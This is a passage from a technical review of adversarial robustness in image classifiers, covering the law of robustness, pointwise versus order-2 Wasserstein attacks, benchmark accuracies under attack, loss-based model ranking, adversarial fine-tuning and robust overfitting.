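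For networks with continuous weights, the bound applies to a different ratio, the average absolute score divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score. This ratio is never larger than the class stability, so an upper limit on it does not limit how far inputs lie from the boundary. A network with 16-bit weights belongs to a finite class, with $\ln|\mathcal F|\approx11p$. But for 10 million weights and the CIFAR-10 values of $N$ and $d$, the square root in the finite-class bound is 0.85 before the constants are included, which is already most of the length of an input.

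Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Every network they analysed had a training accuracy of at least 99%. To estimate class stability, they enlarged an adversarial perturbation of each input until the prediction changed. Wider networks were more stable, and stability rose with test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not track accuracy as closely. The pattern also appeared on MNIST in networks with step-function units, whose scores are discontinuous.

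These results agree with the direction the theorem predicts but do not test the predicted rate. An attack can miss a closer boundary, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the true ones. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the trend may not carry over to accurate models.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, the difference between the worst-case loss on fresh data and on the training sample. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a simple link for the pointwise adversary. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and a root mean squared training error of $e$, its worst-case training loss is at most $(e+L\delta)^2$. No function can have a population loss below $\sigma^2$, so the difference is at least

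$$\sigma^2-(e+L\delta)^2.$$

For an exact fit with $\sigma^2=0.128$, $L=3.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 0.09. This bound is largest when the budget is zero, so it reflects ordinary overfitting to noise, not an effect of the adversary.

More and colleagues combine the inequality with a limit on how well smooth functions can follow noise, and recover the $N^{1/d}$ rate of Wu and colleagues. When they consider only functions with a small population loss under attack, their lower bound on $L$ also depends on the budget, and it levels off at a constant divided by $\delta$ as $N$ grows. But the bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to these functions, so the levelling off comes from the method of proof. More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

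### Steep slopes away from the data

The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, while the first-order adversarial gap depends on its slopes at the data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels even if its mean squared gradient over the population is exponentially small.

A function made of bumps can fit random labels while keeping all its steep slopes where there is almost no data. Take 50,000 random inputs $x_i$ of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with random labels $y_i = \pm1$. With high probability, every two inputs lie more than 1.3 apart. Let $f$ equal $y_i$ within 0.15 of $x_i$, fall linearly to zero at a distance of 0.65, and be zero everywhere else. This function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. But its gradient is zero at every training input, and also at almost every fresh input, because fresh inputs lie about 1.4 from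 the training inputs.

Under squared loss, the first-order gap is therefore zero on the sample and practically zero on the population. A pointwise adversary with a budget below 0.15 cannot raise the training loss, but an order-2 adversary with a budget of 0.1 can raise it from zero to 0.025 by moving 0.6% of each example's mass onto a bump with the opposite label.

To carry a gap from the population to the sample, Kwon and colleagues need a positive lower bound on the mean gradient norm. The law of robustness does not provide one, because a model can satisfy the law and still have zero gradient at every example.

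## Measured vulnerability of image classifiers under Wasserstein attacks

Researchers measure a trained network's vulnerability by recording its accuracy under attack. Most tests use the pointwise adversary. Since 2023, several studies have also used the order-2 adversary, which can divide the budget unevenly between images.

A small example shows how much this freedom can raise the error rate. Suppose four test images lie 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 3 away from the nearest input that the network misclassifies, and the budget is 1. The pointwise adversary can cause errors on only the first two, so the error rate is 50%. The order-2 adversary can use a total squared distance of 4. Moving the first three images takes $0.25+0.81+2.25=3.31$, and the remaining 0.69 is enough to move 7.7% of the fourth image's mass, so the error rate is 77%. An order-1 adversary, which only has to keep the average distance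 to at most 1, reaches 84%. At every finite order, the best plan is to move the images closest to an error first and continue until the budget runs out.

For real networks, the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified input is unknown. An attack that finds a misclassified input gives only an upper bound on this distance. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

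### The 2023 comparison of pointwise and order-2 attacks

Bai and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist pointwise attacks, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Of these networks, 60 were trained to resist changes to each pixel value and 20 to resist Euclidean perturbations. The order-2 attack follows the gradient formula's optimal plan for 50 small steps and scales the perturbations back whenever they exceed the shared budget. The table gives average accuracy under three versions of this attack, each maximising a different loss, and under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four pointwise attacks.

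| Attack | 8/255 per pixel value | Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order 2, score ratio | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Order 2, score ratio, ignoring images already misclassified | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The score ratio is the correct class's lead in score divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed so that higher values are worse.

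The order-2 adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, so the true order-2 accuracy in the first column cannot exceed 57.66%. Two of the three order-2 attacks left accuracy above that, so they missed perturbations that exist. They missed them because they use budget on images the network already misclassifies. With two classes and equally steep scores, an image wrong by a margin of 3 has a cross-entropy gradient $e^3\approx20$ times as large as one right by a margin of 3. The first-order plan therefore moves it about 20 times as far, which raises the loss but adds no error. Setting the loss to zero on misclassified images stops the attack from using budget on them.

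Networks with similar accuracy against the pointwise adversary can differ widely in accuracy against the order-2 Wasserstein adversary. At a budget of $\delta = 8/255$, one network kept 66.6% accuracy against the pointwise adversary and 48.0% against the order-2 adversary, while another kept 66.1% and 59.3%. Pointwise accuracy depends only on how many images have their nearest error more than $\delta$ away, but order-2 accuracy also depends on how far beyond $\delta$ those errors are. If the attacks were about equally effective on both networks, the first has more images whose nearest error is only slightly more than $\delta$ away.

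Successful attacks can give a lower bound on the tested network's population error. If a pointwise attack fools a network on 40% of 10,000 independent test images that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 99% confidence, that the population error under the same adversary is at least 38.5%. The calculation is less direct for Wasserstein attacks of order 2, because the images share one perturbation budget. But no number of successful attacks on individual networks can establish forced vulnerability, because an untested network might be robust. A failed attack also doesn't establish that a network is robust.

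### Estimating lost accuracy from gradients

The 50-step attacks took between 1 and 12 hours per run on a single graphics processor, so Bai and colleagues also derived an estimate that needs no long attack. Let $C$ and $W$ be the average losses on the images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. If each new error raises the loss on that image by about $W-C$, then an adversary who can raise the average loss by $G_\delta$ can cause at most a share $G_\delta/(W-C)$ of new errors. With $A$ for the clean accuracy, $A_\delta$ for the accuracy under attack, and the first-order formula for the gap,

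$$A-A_\delta\ \lesssim\ \frac{\delta\,S_q}{W-C}.$$

For example, if $C=0.2$, $W=1.7$ and $\delta S_q=0.3$, the estimated loss of accuracy is at most 20 percentage points.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption about how much the loss rises with each error. An image that the network barely classifies correctly can be misclassified with almost no increase in loss, so the adversary may cause many more errors than estimated. The theorem rules this out by assuming that attacks within the budget hardly change either the distribution of correctly classified images or that of misclassified ones. No finite test set satisfies this assumption, because an adversary with a small budget can shift every correctly classified image by $\delta$ without changing any prediction.

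On a test set, the theorem's conclusion is also uninformative as $\delta$ goes to 0. Every correctly classified image lies some positive distance from an error, so for Wasserstein orders above 1 the lost accuracy shrinks faster than $\delta$ in any case. Experiments are needed to determine whether the estimate is useful at realistic budgets.

Estimating the lower bound on accuracy under attack took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues found the estimate reliable at small budgets. At 8/255, however, it was higher for some networks than their accuracy under AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack's figure is an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack, the estimate was wrong for those networks. The researchers attribute the failure to the linear approximation, which underestimates the rise in loss at this budget.

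### Stronger attacks on the same kind of network

In the current version of a paper first posted in October 2025, Le and colleagues divide the evaluation into two stages. First they collect misclassified inputs close to each test image. Then they use a linear program to calculate how much of each image's mass to move to each input to maximize the error rate within the budget. With one misclassified input per image, this gives the plan from the four-image example.

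The tests covered ten networks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and four on ImageNet. The budget was 8/255 per pixel value for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. For four of these networks, the table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the tested attacks. ResNet-18 is a common architecture with 18 layers.

| Network | Test images | No attack | Pointwise | Order 2 | Order 1 |
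|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large residual network | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.8% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

If accuracy is zero at order 1, the average distance from a test image to an error is no larger than the budget, with misclassified images counted as distance zero.

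The new method gives much lower order-2 accuracies than the 2023 attack. Average accuracy fell from 45.6% under the old attack to 29.5% under the new one for the CIFAR-10 networks, from 23.2% to 9.1% for CIFAR-100, and from 35.1% to 17.7% for ImageNet. Both stages of the new method contribute to the drop, as results on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 show. Its accuracy was 46.7% under the 2023 attack. Keeping that attack's search method but adding more candidate inputs and optimising the division of mass lowered accuracy to 31.4%, and the new search lowered it further to 25.2%.

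The pointwise adversary has no shared budget to divide, so optimising the division made almost no difference. Against this adversary's limits, AutoAttack was stronger than the new search, reducing accuracy on the same ResNet-18 to 55.5% rather than 58.5%. An evaluator who wants the tightest limit at every order therefore has to run several attacks.

The measured order-2 accuracy of one widely used CIFAR-10 network fell from 52.3% to 34.7% when it was tested with a stronger attack at the same budget. Almost 18 points of its apparent robustness were therefore due to the weaker attack, and its true accuracy under attack may be lower than 34.7%.

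### When worst-case loss ranks models wrongly

Training and many attacks use cross-entropy because its gradients are informative, whereas the error count is flat almost everywhere. But by the theorem of Le and colleagues mentioned at the start, worst-case loss ranks every pair of classifiers by robust accuracy, for every finite sample and every positive budget, only if the loss is a rescaled error count plus an offset for each label. The offsets don't affect the ranking because the adversary cannot change labels, so they add the same amount to every model's loss.

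The loss must be the same for all correct predictions, because otherwise a model that makes more errors can have a lower average loss. For example, under cross-entropy with two classes, model A might give the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the sample and 0.4 on the rest, where it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.10. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 everywhere, so it makes no errors, but its average loss is 0.51. The same can happen with any loss that differs between two correct predictions, as long as model A is wrong on a small enough share of the sample.

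Comparing similar pairs of models shows that all wrong predictions for a label must have the same loss, and that an error must add the same amount to the loss for every label. Le and colleagues extend the argument to positive budgets by placing the examples far apart and keeping the scores constant around each one, so that the adversary can hardly affect the comparison.

The reversal described earlier, between models with robust accuracies of 100% and 1%, used the pointwise adversary. For order 2, the construction of Le and colleagues needs only a single example. With a budget of 1 and two classes, let the example lie at zero:

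- The first model gives the correct class a lead of 10 in score everywhere except at one point, about 1.005 away, where the scores are tied. A tie counts as an error. Moving a mass $m$ to that point uses $m/0.99$ of the allowed mean square of 1, so the adversary can move 99% of the mass there. The robust accuracy is 1%, and the worst-case loss is $0.99\times0.693\approx0.686$.
- The second model gives the correct class a lead of 0.01 everywhere. No perturbation can fool it, so its robust accuracy is 100%, but its loss is 0.688 at every input.

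Ranking by worst-case loss puts the first model ahead. Both models classify the unperturbed example correctly, so ordinary accuracy would not show the difference either. The first model's scores jump at one point. A continuous network's scores cannot jump, but a sufficiently narrow dip would have nearly the same effect.

Accuracy under attack and worst-case cross-entropy can also rank trained networks differently. Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the full test set. One of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, at orders 1 and 2 and for the pointwise adversary.

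They produced more extreme reversals by choosing a single test image for each pair of networks. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost $\ln10\approx2.30$ if all the probabilities are nearly equal, while a wrong one can have a loss as low as 0.693. Because the images were hand-picked, they show that such reversals happen in real networks, but not how often. The comparisons also rely on attacks, which give only lower limits on the worst-case loss and error, so they rank those limits instead of the exact values.

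### Fine-tuning against the order-2 adversary

RobustBench networks were trained to resist pointwise attacks, so their weakness at order 2 might partly reflect that training. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained five of these networks for up to 20 more epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 10,000 images to choose the best epoch. The training loss was the cross-entropy on clean images plus six times a penalty for differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images.

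An order-2 budget applies to the whole training set, but training uses batches of 512 images. The researchers therefore gave each batch a budget of $\delta S_B/S$, where $S_B$ and $S$ are the root mean square gradient norms of the batch and of the whole set. The squares of these budgets average to $\delta^2$, so the combined attack stays within the overall limit as long as the weights stay fixed. They estimated $S$ from a random tenth of the training images.

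The table gives accuracies before and after fine-tuning, at a budget of 8/255 per pixel value.

| Earlier training data | No attack | Pointwise | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (original TRADES network) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only (newer network) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Additional photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
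| 20 million generated images (first network) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million generated images (second network) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Order-2 accuracy rose for all five networks, but clean accuracy fell somewhat. The two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 also improved against the pointwise adversary, while the other three got worse. Bai and colleagues link this decline to fine-tuning on the original images without the extra data used to train those three networks. Retraining only the last layer of the TRADES network made it less robust to both adversaries, so the improvement depended on changing the earlier layers. The figures are the best of eight training configurations per network, so selection may account for part of the gains.

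A larger uncertainty is that the fine-tuned networks may have adapted to the particular attack used to test them, since the order-2 test used the same 20-step method and attack loss as the fine-tuning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that heuristic attacks undermine confidence in measured robustness when the attacks used in training and testing differ.

Le and colleagues' attack lowered the measured order-2 accuracy of the last network in the table by almost 18 points. Fine-tuning had raised that accuracy by less than 4 points. They tested the original network but not the fine-tuned one, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain under their stronger attack.

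### Robust overfitting

The measurements so far use test images. Robustness on the training images can be much higher, and it can keep improving while robustness on test images gets worse. More and colleagues call this pattern robust overfitting. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures it as the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images. On CIFAR-10, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found more severe robust overfitting at larger training budgets, and relatively little at 2/255.

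Training against a Wasserstein adversary does not prevent robust overfitting. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and measured their test accuracy under a ten-step pointwise attack with a budget of 8/255. The table compares accuracy at the best and last epochs, averaged over three runs.

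| Training method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 52.91% | 45.16% | 29.37% | 21.87% |
| Wasserstein | 53.23% | 46.60% | 29.35% | 22.07% |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 51.95% | 48.58% | 28.95% | 23.09% |

The decline typically begins shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, which came at epoch 100 in these runs. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified robustly at its best epoch but not at its last. The network still classified most of them correctly without an attack, so further training had mainly moved the decision boundary closer to them.

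Liu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting largely to the difference between the training sample and the population. Their remedy, in the last row of the table, lets the adversary move the images and then also change their weights in the average loss, as long as the relative entropy between the old and new weights is at most $\gamma$. Training then puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss under attack.

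They prove that for all network weights at once, the pointwise worst-case loss on the population is at most the training loss against this combined adversary at a slightly larger budget. The guarantee holds with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma N}\Big(\frac4\eta\Big)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\eta$ needed to cover the space of possible examples, and $\eta$ depends on the increase in budget. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and their default $\gamma=0.1$, this probability is positive only if $m$ is below about 3,600. Liu and colleagues argue that the covering number is manageable because CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26. But even two balls per dimension would make $m=2^{26}$, or 67 million. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for this data set, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

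In those experiments, reweighting roughly halved the decline on CIFAR-10, from 6.6 to 3.4 points, but it also lowered peak robust accuracy. Stopping ordinary Wasserstein training at its best epoch would give 53.2% robust accuracy, more than the reweighted network reached at any point. This comparison slightly favours early stopping, because the researchers used the test images to identify the best epoch. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.2 reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 84.8% at $\gamma=0$.

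The ten-step attack also makes all these networks look more robust than they are. At the last epoch, the Wasserstein-trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.6% under the ten-step attack and 42.8% under AutoAttack, and the reweighted network's was 48.6% and 44.1%. Still, the architecture and training images stayed the same throughout training, so neither forced the additional vulnerability that appeared after the best epoch, unless the attack was less effective against the earlier weights.
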